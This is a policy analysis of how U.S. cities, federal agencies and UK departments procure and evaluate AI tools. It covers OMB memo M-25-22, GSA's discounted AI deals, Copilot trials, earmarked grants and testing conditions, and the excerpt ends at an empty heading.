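A large purchase begins when a department describes what it needs and publishes a request for proposals. Vendors respond, and a committee scores them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a city where ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan, then invited the top three to give live demonstrations. A city and the winning vendor then agree on a contract, which in some cities needs the council's approval. Later, the city decides whether to renew it.

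OMB memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers the AI that federal agencies buy and goes through these stages one by one. Like its companion, M-25-21, it does not apply to a city that buys AI with a federal grant. It has applied to new solicitations since 30 September 2025, and it also applies when an agency renews an older contract.

| Stage | Test that a buyer could require | What M-25-22 asks of federal agencies |
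|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | A record of how things work without the tool | Identify likely uses and risks |
| Market research | A trial under realistic conditions | Seek demonstrations and tests where practicable |
| Request for proposals | The same error rates from every bidder | Tell vendors what documents high-impact uses will require |
| Choosing a winner | Local validation of the leading bids | Test the proposed tools "to the greatest extent practicable" |
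| Contract | Access for an independent evaluator | Secure the right to monitor and evaluate the tool regularly |
| Use | A new test after each major update | Monitor performance and, where practicable, the tool's value |
| Renewal or exit | Proof that the tool met its target | Set criteria for ending its use, where practicable |

The memo's best rule is that an agency evaluating a tool independently must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the tool will handle in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it. This would prevent a vendor from programming the test answers into its product, as the government accused eClinicalWorks of doing.

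Other parts of M-25-22 are weaker. Agencies can skip testing the bids if they decide it is not practicable, and they can let the vendor do the later testing if they supervise it closely. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors prove that a new version works before releasing it. The memo also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. An agency could therefore receive a lot of AI through updates to its office software without having to test any of it.

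### How AI gets around city reviews

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI, so they depended on outside suppliers.

The employees described several ways cities get AI without a request for proposals. Staff can buy anything below a set price with a government purchasing card, or sign up for a free service such as ChatGPT. A company, foundation or university can donate a tool, as the data company Palantir did when it gave New Orleans predictive policing software. A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing the terms. Vendors also add AI to software the city already uses. Several employees had struggled to turn these features off, and one city stopped paying for Zoom because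 it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

The price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do, so reviewing only purchases above a certain price makes less sense for AI than for office furniture. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. Some cities have ways to catch such tools. One sends every deal with a company, including donations, through a central review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

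Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches governments by these side routes. The interviews make that plausible, but nobody counted the purchases. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. City employees may not know the total either. One said their city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had.

### What vendors tell cities

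Staff can question vendors during a formal purchase, but vendors often refused to answer. Some would not say how accurate a tool was for different groups of people, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. One vendor told an IT director, called Rebecca in the study, that basic performance figures were "proprietary". Rebecca's city required an AI review before any purchase, and Rebecca turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

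Cities that did get accuracy figures often could not interpret them. One privacy manager asked vendors for these figures but did not know which values were good enough. Vendors also calculated the figures on their own data, so buyers could not compare products. Testing products locally would solve both problems, but when a vendor kept its software behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it.

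The contract therefore strongly affects what a city can find out later. Cities were adopting clauses from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, including one that gives them the right to monitor and audit the AI's performance. But staff who buy a tool by card accept the vendor's standard terms, and those who piggyback on another government's contract often accept the terms it negotiated.

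A weak contract can leave a city with little help. One contract limited a city to five support calls. Another city wanted to know whether its gunshot detector was still effective, but the vendor provided neither performance figures nor advice on measuring performance, so staff had to develop their own metrics. Some vendors were much more helpful. A drone company explained where its technology was inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to avoid flying the drones there.

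### Grants, gifts, trials and small purchases

Johnson and colleagues do not list grants among the ways that purchases avoid review. This is weak evidence that grants leave a city's purchasing rules in place, because the study covered how cities buy AI rather than how they pay for it. A city could spend a grant through a full competition, a piggyback contract or a purchasing card. In Seattle and Oakland, the main failure came earlier, when elected officials accepted the money without understanding what it would buy.

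Grants are easy to confuse with gifts, free trials and small purchases, because all four cost the city little at first.

| | Who pays the rest of the price | Ordinary purchasing review | Cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers, through the funder | Probably applies if the full price is above the threshold | The city pays in full when the grant ends |
| Gift | The donor | Often skipped | Upkeep, or the full price if the donor stops |
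| Free or nearly free trial | The vendor | Often skipped | The full price at renewal |
| Small purchase | Nobody, because the price is low | Often skipped | The same low price, multiplied if more staff use the tool |

The best time to test also differs. A tool bought mostly with grant money is best tested before the purchase, because the public loses that money if the tool turns out to be useless. A tool that the vendor lends free for a year can be tested during that year, since the public pays nothing for it, although a bad tool could still do harm.

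The financial risk of a free trial comes at renewal, when the city has to decide whether to pay full price. If the city gave the tool to a random half of its staff during the trial, it could compare their work with everyone else's instead of relying mostly on staff opinions, as it would have to if everyone had the tool.

### Nearly free AI for federal agencies

The US government has recently accepted nearly free trials of AI on a large scale. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, began offering agencies ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA, 2025). It offered Anthropic's Claude at the same price that month and added xAI's Grok for 42 cents in September. All three offers came shortly before M-25-22 began to apply to new solicitations. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people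 access to AI, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

GSA's chief AI officer described the agency's tests of the models in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. A safety team tried to provoke harmful answers, such as hate speech, from each family of models, with and without instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. These laboratory tests can identify a model that is unsafe to use, but they cannot show whether a safe one would help a benefits office answer letters.

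GSA launched USAi, a free platform where agencies could try and compare several models before buying. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, according to Bordoloi (2026). But GSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did not agree to develop ways of evaluating AI in employees' real work until March 2026, seven months after the first $1 offer (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026).

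Testing has since become more expensive. GSA's *Buy SI*, a buying guide updated in November 2026 (the agency now calls AI "super intelligence"), lists a platform fee for USAi on top of the cost of using the models. Grok still costs 42 cents per agency until March 2027. An agency may pay less for the tool than for the test, the same imbalance that made the city in the earlier example stop testing. The guide recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results, but doesn't make this a condition of the discount.

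Grok's record suggests that a bad test result can influence some government buyers without stopping GSA from selling the model. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team had warned senior officials about Grok's safety. GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely because of these safety concerns, but continued to sell it. A GSA official said that the agency evaluated all frontier models rigorously. The Star's *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) cited a single unnamed source who said that xAI lost a bid in April 2026 to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok had not met the department's requirements. If the source is right, the department's ordinary purchasing checks worked.

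Political decisions can also override any test. In 2026 GSA removed Claude from USAi and from its purchasing schedule, citing an order from President Trump. By November GSA was selling Claude again.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. But an agency saves nothing from a discount on a tool it would not otherwise have bought, and the figure does not show whether the tools were useful. In GSA's announcement of a new deal with OpenAI, Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, defended the cheap offers by saying that agencies had wanted to try the technology before "a lengthy acquisition". That is a good reason for a trial if someone measures the results before it ends.

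Under the new deal, which started in October 2026, agencies get 50 per cent off OpenAI's usage charges for 27 months. They now pay more when staff use ChatGPT more, so they have a stronger reason to check whether that use is worthwhile. However, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that the government has already lost its bargaining power because of the steep discounts. She told a webinar that FedScoop covered that employees have built their work around the tools, and that most people would rather keep what they have than switch.

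### A central fund that agencies repay

The Technology Modernization Fund gives federal agencies a better reason to be careful, because they usually have to repay much of the money even if the project saves nothing. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that agencies have had to repay at least half of each new investment since February 2024, with some exceptions, and that the fund has favoured full repayment since May 2025.

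The fund also transfers money in instalments, so its board can see how a project is going before the agency has received everything. It is less clear how often an instalment depends on results. One of the fund's newest projects, a $17.3 million investment in AI agents at the State Department, started in July 2026. By early October the department had received more than half of the money, Will reports. At that speed, the board has little chance to learn whether the agents work before the fund has transferred most of the money.

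GAO compared the savings that agencies had promised with those they had achieved. By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, 24 of which expected to save $1.06 billion in total. Those 24 projects had saved $13.5 million by then, but nearly all of the expected savings belong to projects that will not reach their full savings until fiscal year 2027 or later.

The completed projects are more worrying. GAO assessed six, and only two had met their targets or were on track to do so. Together the six received $38.5 million and were expected to save about $62 million, but had saved only $6.4 million. The Department of Housing and Urban Development accounted for most of the shortfall. It spent $13.9 million on moving away from an old mainframe and expected to save $48 million, but saved nothing compared with its original costs. In June 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs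 also cut the expected savings from its unfinished identity system from $210 million to $35 million.

Most of these projects did not involve AI, and savings are a poor measure of many of them. Agencies expected no savings from another 37 projects, which were meant to improve security or services. GSA also objected that the audit left out costs the agencies had avoided. Still, the audit shows why a funder should check forecasts against results, because the agencies had won the money with estimates that looked reliable.

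The savings promised from the newer AI projects will be harder to check. The State Department expects its agents to save more than 100,000 hours of staff time a year, which it values at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. At 100,000 hours, the second-year figure works out to $200 an hour. The department's budget will not fall by the value of the time saved unless it cuts staff or avoids hiring, so an auditor would have to ask what employees did with the extra time.

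The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) may lapse again. Its authority lapsed in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. Congress later restored it, but *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the current extension runs out on 11 December. Will writes that the fund's acting director wanted to make new investments before that date. Similar deadlines seem to have led other federal agencies to start worse IT projects.

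### Two trials of Microsoft Copilot

Two British trials examined what happens to the time AI saves. Both ran from about October to December 2024 and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The larger trial seemed to show a big benefit, but the smaller one found no evidence that Copilot made a department more productive.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade |
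|---|---|---|
| Staff with licences | 20,000, across government | 1,000, in one department |
| Who received them | Staff across departments, in proportion to their size | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Main measures | Usage, reported time savings and satisfaction | Usage, diaries, interviews and observed tasks |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day on average | Small savings on most tasks, though some took longer |
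| Productivity | Inferred from the time saved | No evidence of improvement |

Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the larger trial. Werner's *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (2025) says that civil servants reported the saving of 26 minutes a day themselves. That is about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, and few people could estimate such a saving accurately without timing themselves. But IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that 82 per cent of users would not want to go back to working without the tool.

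The smaller trial also found that Copilot saved most users time, especially on written work. Its evaluators looked for signs that the department was getting more done but found none, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). They drew on usage records, diaries and exercises in which they watched people work, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*.

Staff with Copilot produced PowerPoint slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. If a colleague then spent ten minutes fixing them, the department would lose three minutes, even though the person who made the slides could truthfully report saving seven.

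The trials do not contradict each other. Both found that people saved time, but only the Department for Business and Trade asked whether this led to more or better work. An official who read only one of the reports might buy Copilot for everyone or cancel it, depending on which one they read.

The second official would also be claiming too much, because the smaller trial could easily have missed a real gain of a few per cent. Only about 300 participants agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data, and the Department for Business and Trade had no comparison group to show how the same work would have gone without Copilot. Productivity is also hard to define for someone who writes policy advice.

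A third trial, described in the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), did have a comparison group. The trial involved 3,549 of the department's staff, and evaluators surveyed both users and non-users. After statistical adjustment, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. But Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department had not assigned licences at random or surveyed staff before the trial. People who were already happier or more confident may have been more likely to get a licence, and users were again judging their own work.

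The Department for Business and Trade came closest to a better design. It chose about 300 of its users at random, so it could also have chosen a similar group at random to go without Copilot for three months. Evaluators could then have given both groups the same tasks and asked colleagues to mark the results without telling them who had used the tool. The department would have needed no extra licences.

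## Is the earmark itself the cause of weak evaluation?

Nobody has shown that earmarked money makes recipients evaluate technology less. The earlier example of the city with a 90 per cent grant gives a good reason to expect it, but many hospitals also fail to test AI they buy with their own money, so earmarks can't be the whole explanation for weak evaluation. The closest real comparison comes from foreign aid, where earmarked projects did worse than others even though donors demanded more reports on them.

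### The comparison it would take

To isolate the effect of an earmark, a researcher would compare similar organisations that buy the same tool at about the same time, some with earmarked money and some without. If the others use flexible grants, the comparison shows the effect of the restriction alone. A city that buys a bad tool with a flexible grant gives up something else it could have bought, but like a city with an earmarked grant, it doesn't have to raise local taxes. If the others spend their own budgets, the result also includes the effect of spending less local money on the tool.

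Some of the data for such a study exists. In the 2012 programme year, 619 state and local governments used flexible JAG money to buy car or body cameras, according to Crump. A researcher could compare them with police departments that bought cameras using grants reserved for cameras. But few federal programmes record what kinds of equipment their grants pay for. Also, a department that chooses cameras over everything else JAG money could buy may be unusually keen on them.

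### Rival explanations

Several other things could explain why recipients of earmarked money test so little, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Main cause of weak evaluation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The earmark | The same department tests less when its money can buy only AI |
| Little in-house expertise | Departments without analysts test little, whoever pays |
| Vendor secrecy | Testing depends on the product, whoever pays |
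| Political urgency | Testing drops after a crisis, for grants and ordinary purchases alike |
| Early adopters seeking grants | Grant winners already tested differently before they won |
| A general habit of not testing | Testing is about as rare when departments spend their own money |

There is fairly good evidence that expertise affects whether organisations evaluate their work, though it comes mostly from charities. A report from Indiana University's O'Neill School found that the state's nonprofits were more likely to evaluate their programmes if they had more staff and a habit of documenting and monitoring their work. It found that these factors "dwarf" the importance of the funding source. But funding and expertise are hard to separate, because a grant can pay for an analyst.

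Vendors can prevent a test regardless of who pays for the software. Johnson and colleagues found that some cities had to sign a contract before they could use it at all. However, an earmark could make vendors more secretive if only one product qualifies for the money, as seemed likely in Kansas in 2024.

Political urgency is especially hard to rule out, because the same crisis can lead to both the earmark and a rushed purchase. After a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, President Obama proposed paying half the cost of body cameras for local police. A department that bought cameras that winter might have rushed even without federal money. Comparing purchases made in the same months would help, if some departments used only their own money.

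Early adopters could bias a comparison in either direction. Enthusiasts may see no need for a test, but the departments that adopt new tools first are often large ones that can afford analysts. *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy* (Strom, 2016) reports a 2014 national survey in which 28 per cent of police agencies with at least 250 officers had recently used predictive software, compared with 4 per cent of all agencies. For gunshot detectors, the figures were 15 and 1 per cent. The paper adds that one department can be ahead on body cameras and behind on licence-plate readers, so a researcher would need to know how keen each department was on the particular tool.

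Crump's cases also suggest local explanations, though she warns that they cannot show causes. Seattle's police did not keep their council informed, whereas Oakland's staff did. Crump blames much of the problem in San Diego on the structure of the association of local governments that was supposed to supervise ARJIS. Federal money did not create that structure, although a funder could have insisted on better oversight in all three places.

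Private money can cause similar problems. According to EFF, the billionaire Chris Larsen gave $9.4 million for a police surveillance centre in San Francisco and backed a successful ballot measure that lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year without oversight. His gift wasn't a public earmark, but it was restricted to a particular centre in much the same way, so the case doesn't show that restrictions are harmless.

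The best argument that the earmark itself weakens evaluation is still about budgets. According to the guide in Police Chief Magazine, software subscriptions compete with staffing and overtime for money, so a chief has to ask whether a tool works well enough to justify its annual cost. An earmarked grant removes that competition while it lasts. But the guide is only offering advice, and chiefs who pay for software from their own budgets may not follow it.

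### What existing studies compare

No published study in policing, health care or public IT appears to examine whether organisations evaluate technology more or less often depending on who paid for it. The best-known police studies don't, but one that does may exist in health care or public IT, where the literature is large and scattered.

Strom's survey covered 749 police agencies, and researchers also visited 22 of them. Agencies seemed to buy technology ad hoc, in response to decisions by senior staff, perceived needs, public demands and available funding. The departments that researchers visited often introduced technology without a clear plan to measure whether it worked. This suggests that weak evaluation is widespread, but the main findings do not separate grant-funded purchases from others. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, concluded that departments need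 a "robust internal technology evaluation process", and they would need one whoever paid for the technology.

The evidence on licence-plate readers is similarly mixed. *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2019) surveyed agencies with at least 100 officers and found that two-thirds or more used the readers, over three times as many as ten years earlier. Departments seldom tracked how officers used them, and there was little strong evidence that they prevented crime. Lum and colleagues think federal and state funding, advocacy by police leaders and the technology's intuitive appeal probably all helped the readers spread. Any of these could have led departments to buy readers without testing them.

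An older programme shows why the comparison is hard to find. In the late 1990s, the COPS Office began offering money for cameras in patrol cars. Strom reports that 11 per cent of state police and highway patrol agencies had such cameras before the funding arrived in 2000, and nearly three-quarters had them by 2004. In 2002 the International Association of Chiefs of Police studied 47 state agencies that had received the grants. Many had designed systems that could not store and retrieve that much video, and some thought they had spent too little time researching the technology beforehand.

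The study's findings are consistent with easy money leading to careless buying, but they can't establish it because every agency in the study had received a grant. Only 49 states have a state police agency, so there were almost no others to compare them with. Agencies that paid for their own cameras may have made the same mistakes.

Studies of charities do compare organisations by their funding, and one offers some evidence against the idea that earmarks weaken evaluation. Imagine Canada (2019), an organisation that supports Canadian charities, reported that charities with external funding tended to spend a larger share of their budget on evaluation. Only 20 per cent of the externally funded charities had received money specifically for evaluation. Funders may have asked for evaluations without paying for them, or charities that were good at evaluation may have attracted more funding. External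 funding also isn't always earmarked. At least some of the motivation to evaluate comes from charities themselves. *Evaluation and Evaluative Rigor in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mitchell and Berlan), based on a survey of 311 American charities, reports that wanting to improve their programmes was among the main reasons for evaluating.

Hospitals may be the easiest place to study whether the earmark itself weakens evaluation. The data behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* already cover local evaluation, hospital size, ownership and operating margins. If the survey also recorded who paid for each model, researchers could compare evaluation by funding source among hospitals with similar resources.

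### Earmarked aid projects

Technology grants lack a comparison between projects with and without earmarks. Foreign aid comes closest to providing one, because the same organisation often runs some projects with earmarked money and others with core funding, which it can spend as it sees fit. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020.

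The researchers started with the World Bank, whose Independent Evaluation Group rates projects on measures such as whether they met their objectives. Comparing projects within one organisation removes many of the differences between buyers that would complicate a study of police departments. Donors might still earmark money for projects that were harder to begin with, so the researchers also used an instrumental-variable analysis, which tries to isolate differences in earmarking that are unrelated to a project's prospects. They then checked whether the results extended to the other four organisations.

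Earmarked projects performed worse than comparable projects with core funding and were less cost-effective. Heinzel and colleagues argue that this is because donors require extra reporting and sometimes extra evaluation for earmarked money, which takes up staff time and leaves less room to adapt a project to local problems. *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation* (Ihl, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of 36 publications, also found that core funding seemed to produce better project-level results.

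These findings are about how well projects performed, so they don't show whether earmarked projects were evaluated less than others. If anything, donors checked the earmarked ones more. Aid earmarks also usually specify a country, topic or project, so a World Bank official has more room for judgment than a school that can buy only gun-detection software.

The aid research also suggests that an earmark could weaken testing by taking up staff time with reporting. A police department with a 24-month COPS Office grant has to file about 12 financial and performance reports. In a small department, the person who writes them may be the only one who could have organised a test.

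### Why losing applicants are a poor comparison

Comparing departments that won a technology grant with those that applied and lost would at least ensure that both groups wanted the technology. But many unsuccessful applicants will never buy it, so they will have nothing to evaluate.

Suppose 100 departments win a grant for gunshot detectors, all of them buy one, and 15 evaluate it rigorously. Another 100 apply and lose, but 20 of them buy a detector anyway, and six of those evaluate it rigorously. The grant seems to have increased evaluation if we compare all applicants (15 per cent of winners against 6 per cent of losers), but to have reduced it if we compare only the departments that bought a detector (15 per cent against 30 per cent).

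Neither figure shows how the grant affected how carefully a department tested. The first mostly reflects that winners had detectors to test. The second compares all the winners with the 20 losers that wanted a detector enough to pay for it themselves, and those losers may well have had more money and more analysts. Funders may also choose winners partly for promising a good evaluation.

A researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly lost, as Holmgren and Bates did with hospitals' safety ratings. The two groups would be more alike, but most of the narrow losers might still have no detector to evaluate.

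### A trial with 200 recipients

A better design would give every department money and randomize only the terms. Suppose a government offers the same sum to 200 police departments, with a randomly chosen half required to spend it on AI and the rest free to spend it on anything. For now, assume that all 200 buy AI. Suppose also that three years later, 15 of the 100 departments with earmarked money have published a rigorous evaluation, compared with 30 of the 100 with flexible money.

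The gap is 15 percentage points. Its approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100),

or about 4 to 26 points. This would be good evidence that the earmark reduced evaluation, because the lottery makes it unlikely that expertise, urgency or enthusiasm differed much between the groups. It would leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

The example also probably overstates how often police departments publish rigorous evaluations. If the figures were 3 and 6 out of 100, the flexible group would still evaluate twice as often, but the interval would run from about −3 to 9 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that small, the government would need roughly 750 departments in each group. It could use fewer departments if it counted something more common, such as local validation.

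Because both groups receive free money, this trial would measure only the effect of the restriction. To learn whether departments are more careful when they have to contribute some of their own money, the government would need a third group that had to do so.

### When fewer departments buy AI

Many departments with flexible money would spend it on officers or cars. This can create a gap in evaluation even if the earmark doesn't change how carefully any department tests.

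Suppose each group of 100 departments contains 40 that would buy AI whether or not the money was earmarked, and 12 of these would evaluate it. The other 60 would buy AI only with earmarked money. They have less expertise and interest, so only three of them would evaluate it.

| | Earmarked money | Flexible money |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that buy AI | 100 | 40 |
| Departments that evaluate it | 12 + 3 = 15 | 12 |
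| Share of buyers that evaluate | 15% | 30% |
| Tools in use without an evaluation | 85 | 28 |

The 15-point gap reappears even though no department in the table has become less careful, because the earmark has brought in departments that were less likely to test. With only 40 buyers in the flexible group, the interval also widens to about −1 to 31 points. The bias could run the other way if the departments that chose AI with flexible money were enthusiasts who saw no need to test it.

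The totals alone don't show how many of the 15 evaluations in the earmarked group came from the 40 departments that would have bought AI anyway. The evaluation rate among those departments could be anywhere from zero, if none did, to 37.5 per cent, if all 15 did. The rate in the flexible group is 30 per cent, so the earmark could have lowered these departments' rate by as much as 30 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7.5, even before allowing for chance.

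Counting only buyers also leaves out some of the most useful tests. A department with flexible money might test a tool, find that it doesn't work and hire an officer instead. It would not be counted, even though it tested the tool before deciding, as a careful buyer should.

The government could avoid much of this by asking departments to choose a tool before the lottery and admitting only those that planned to buy one on either set of terms. It would then count every test of the chosen tool, including tests that led a department not to buy it. But this trial would exclude the departments that want AI only because the money can buy nothing else. In the table, those departments account for 57 of the 85 unevaluated tools in use.

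## What conditions could be attached to public money for AI?

A funder can attach conditions to money for AI at every stage, from the application to the final report. Recipients can formally meet most of these conditions without learning whether the tool works, so a good condition also specifies who does the work, what they measure and what happens to the money afterwards. For expensive or risky tools, the most useful condition is probably that recipients take part in one shared evaluation, because few could afford a sound one on their own.

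### From the application to the final report

| Stage | Condition | Who carries it out | What it prevents | How recipients can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Disclosure of AI use | Applicant | A funder not knowing what it paid for | Buying the AI later, without mentioning it |
| Application | Named problem and baseline | Applicant | Choosing a product first and a use for it later | Picking an unusually bad year as the baseline |
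| Acceptance | Approval by elected officials | City council | Purchases the council has never heard of | Burying the item in a long agenda |
| Before purchase | Local validation | Recipient | Paying for a tool that fails on local data | Testing only easy cases |
| Award | Evaluation set-aside | Funder | Spending the test money on equipment | Calling ordinary training "evaluation" |
| Award | Independent evaluator | Researchers whom the funder picks | Developers marking their own work | Handing over data late or incomplete |
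| Use | Staged release | Funder | Losing the whole sum on a failing tool | Setting milestones that only count installations |
| Use | Incident reports | Recipient and vendor | Other buyers repeating the same harm | Defining "incident" narrowly |
| Results | Public results register | Funder | Bad results disappearing | Filing a vague summary |
| Closure | Rule for stopping | Funder, using the evaluator's report | Paying for a useless tool again | Changing the target after seeing the results |

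Disclosure of AI use has to come first, because a funder can't set conditions for AI it doesn't know about. The Federation of American Scientists wants funding notices to require disclosure, with more detail for risky uses and little for routine ones. It also warns that grant winners will probably buy AI regardless of what they proposed, so recipients should have to tell the funder about later purchases too.

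A baseline shows what happens without the tool. ITIF's *Police Tech*, from a think tank that favours wider use of technology, reports that the ShotSpotter gunshot detector alerted Oakland's police to more than 6,000 gunshots in 2020, and that nobody had phoned the police about 91 per cent of them. Phone calls are a sensible baseline for a detector, but the figure doesn't show how often officers found anything when they arrived. An applicant can cheat by choosing a baseline year when crime was unusually high, since crime would probably have fallen anyway. Asking for three years of data makes this harder.

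In *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021), Catherine Crump draws on cases like Seattle's and Oakland's. Her main proposal is a law that would require approval by local elected representatives, through a public process, for all federally funded surveillance technology. The police would also need a formal policy on when they will use the technology, how they will evaluate its effectiveness and how they will handle the data. If Congress doesn't act, she suggests a voluntary pledge by leading police departments.

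The Policing Project (2024), a centre at New York University's law school, has made similar proposals. It wants elected representatives to approve a grant before the police accept it, and it wants public policies that name the vendor, the authorised users and the penalties for misuse. Police would also have to tell defendants about any surveillance technology used in their case.

Oakland's council approved its surveillance centre alongside 64 other items, so a vote alone guarantees little scrutiny. A funder could require a separate public vote and require that the council be told the yearly cost after the grant ends. It could also ask for a second vote once the police have chosen and tested a product, because there may be no results to discuss at the first vote.

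### A checklist for testing police AI

*Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, is the most detailed of these proposals on how to run the test. The committee was set up to advise the president. The subcommittee that wrote the checklist included an assistant police chief from Miami, Palantir's head of AI and an official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The full committee approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*.

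A department using the checklist first describes the tool, lists the cases in which officers may not use it, and writes down what officers will do differently when they have it, which identifies the baseline. The department then picks the most rigorous method it can manage. A blind randomised trial, in which officers don't know whether a recommendation came from the AI, ranks highest. Ordinary randomised trials come next, followed by staggered roll-outs, comparisons with a place that lacks the tool, simple before-and-after studies and, last, matching individual cases to similar ones.

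Next, the department chooses what to measure. The measures cover each use of the tool, such as false alarms and officer hours, and the whole department, such as the share of crimes it solves, false arrests and complaints. The department has to be able to collect every measure both with and without the tool, and it compares errors across groups of people. Finally, it decides how long the test will run and when to repeat it. NAIAC advises basing the timing of a retest on the first results, how fast the tool is likely to change and whether other departments will be testing it.

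NAIAC recommended publishing the plan and the results even if the agency does not adopt the tool. It also proposed letting an agency skip the test if another agency has tested the tool under "substantially similar conditions" and for the same uses. That could save a lot of money, but a vendor might argue that a gunshot detector tested in a flat suburb needs no new test among tall buildings.

The committee softened its advice before approving it. The July 2024 draft recommended that federal police follow the checklist. By September, the checklist had become an example, and the recommendation covered only openness, a baseline, a method and meaningful measures. OMB has since replaced the memo that the committee wanted to strengthen.

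NAIAC proposed grants to test AI at several state and local police departments at once. AI companies would propose the tests, departments would volunteer, and the money would cover equipment and researchers. A company would probably prefer departments where its product does well, so the funder should choose among the volunteers or draw lots.

### While the tool is in use

The Technology Modernization Fund already releases money in stages. Staged release lets a funder act on bad news only if the next instalment depends on a result.

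Incident reports cover harm that average results can hide, such as a wrongful arrest or a leak of confidential data. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they would make it easier to enforce existing laws, including civil rights law. But a department that fears losing its grant has a reason not to report incidents. The funder could promise that an honest report won't by itself reduce the award, and it could penalise concealment. The Federation also wants agencies to encourage whistleblowers.

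A public register would save researchers a great deal of work. According to the Policing Project, a Georgetown team spent a year and made more than 100 records requests to find out how police used facial recognition. In 2024 the team's report was eight years old and still the best public account. Regular reporting need not be a large burden, since many vendors can automate summary statistics, according to minutes published by NAIAC (2024). NAIAC's law-enforcement subcommittee backed public summaries of how police use high-risk AI, with six members in favour and three absent.

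The last condition is a rule for when to stop. The Policing Project argues that the government should have to show a concrete benefit before anyone weighs a tool's drawbacks, and should stop using the tool if it can't show one. ITIF reasonably objects that a department may give up on a tool and only later discover how to use it well. A funder could therefore stop paying but let the department reapply with a different use and a new test. The funder has less control over a city that keeps the tool with its own money, but it can make sure the council sees the results before renewing the contract.

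### Matching the test to the risk

Applying all ten conditions to every purchase would be a waste. Suppose a department buys software that transcribes interviews. A clerk could check 50 transcripts against the recordings, looking especially for wrong names, wrong numbers and a missing "not". The department would also compare errors across accents and find out where the vendor stores the recordings. This might take a week, and somebody could repeat it after each major update.

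Suppose police use software to search camera footage for people who match a suspect's description. If it scans 20,000 people and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will flag 20 innocent people in a search for one suspect. Police may stop or arrest some of them. This tool needs a public vote, a comparison of errors by race, an independent trial and a record of what officers did after each match.

| | Transcription tool | Tool that flags suspects |
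|---|---|---|
| Main risk | A wrong or leaked transcript | Police stopping or arresting the wrong person |
| Before purchase | A sample of local recordings | Local footage with known answers, and a public vote |
| During use | Spot checks | Independent trial and incident reports |
| Reason to stop | Corrections take longer than typing | Too many false matches, or no gain in solved cases |

A tool's risk depends on how it is used as well as on the product. The NAIAC checklist includes a question on whether police will use the output to justify a search, a seizure or a warrant. If they do, even a transcription tool needs a stricter test. The risk also rises if the software turns recordings into finished police reports, because an inaccurate report could lead to charges against an innocent person, as the Federation of American Scientists warns.

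A tool's price affects who should pay for the test. A 2020 Bard College study cited by ITIF found that 1,103 state and local police agencies had acquired drones, at an average cost of nearly $30,000. Most got them through donations or grants. The shared test described earlier makes the most sense for tools this cheap.

### A $10 million police fund

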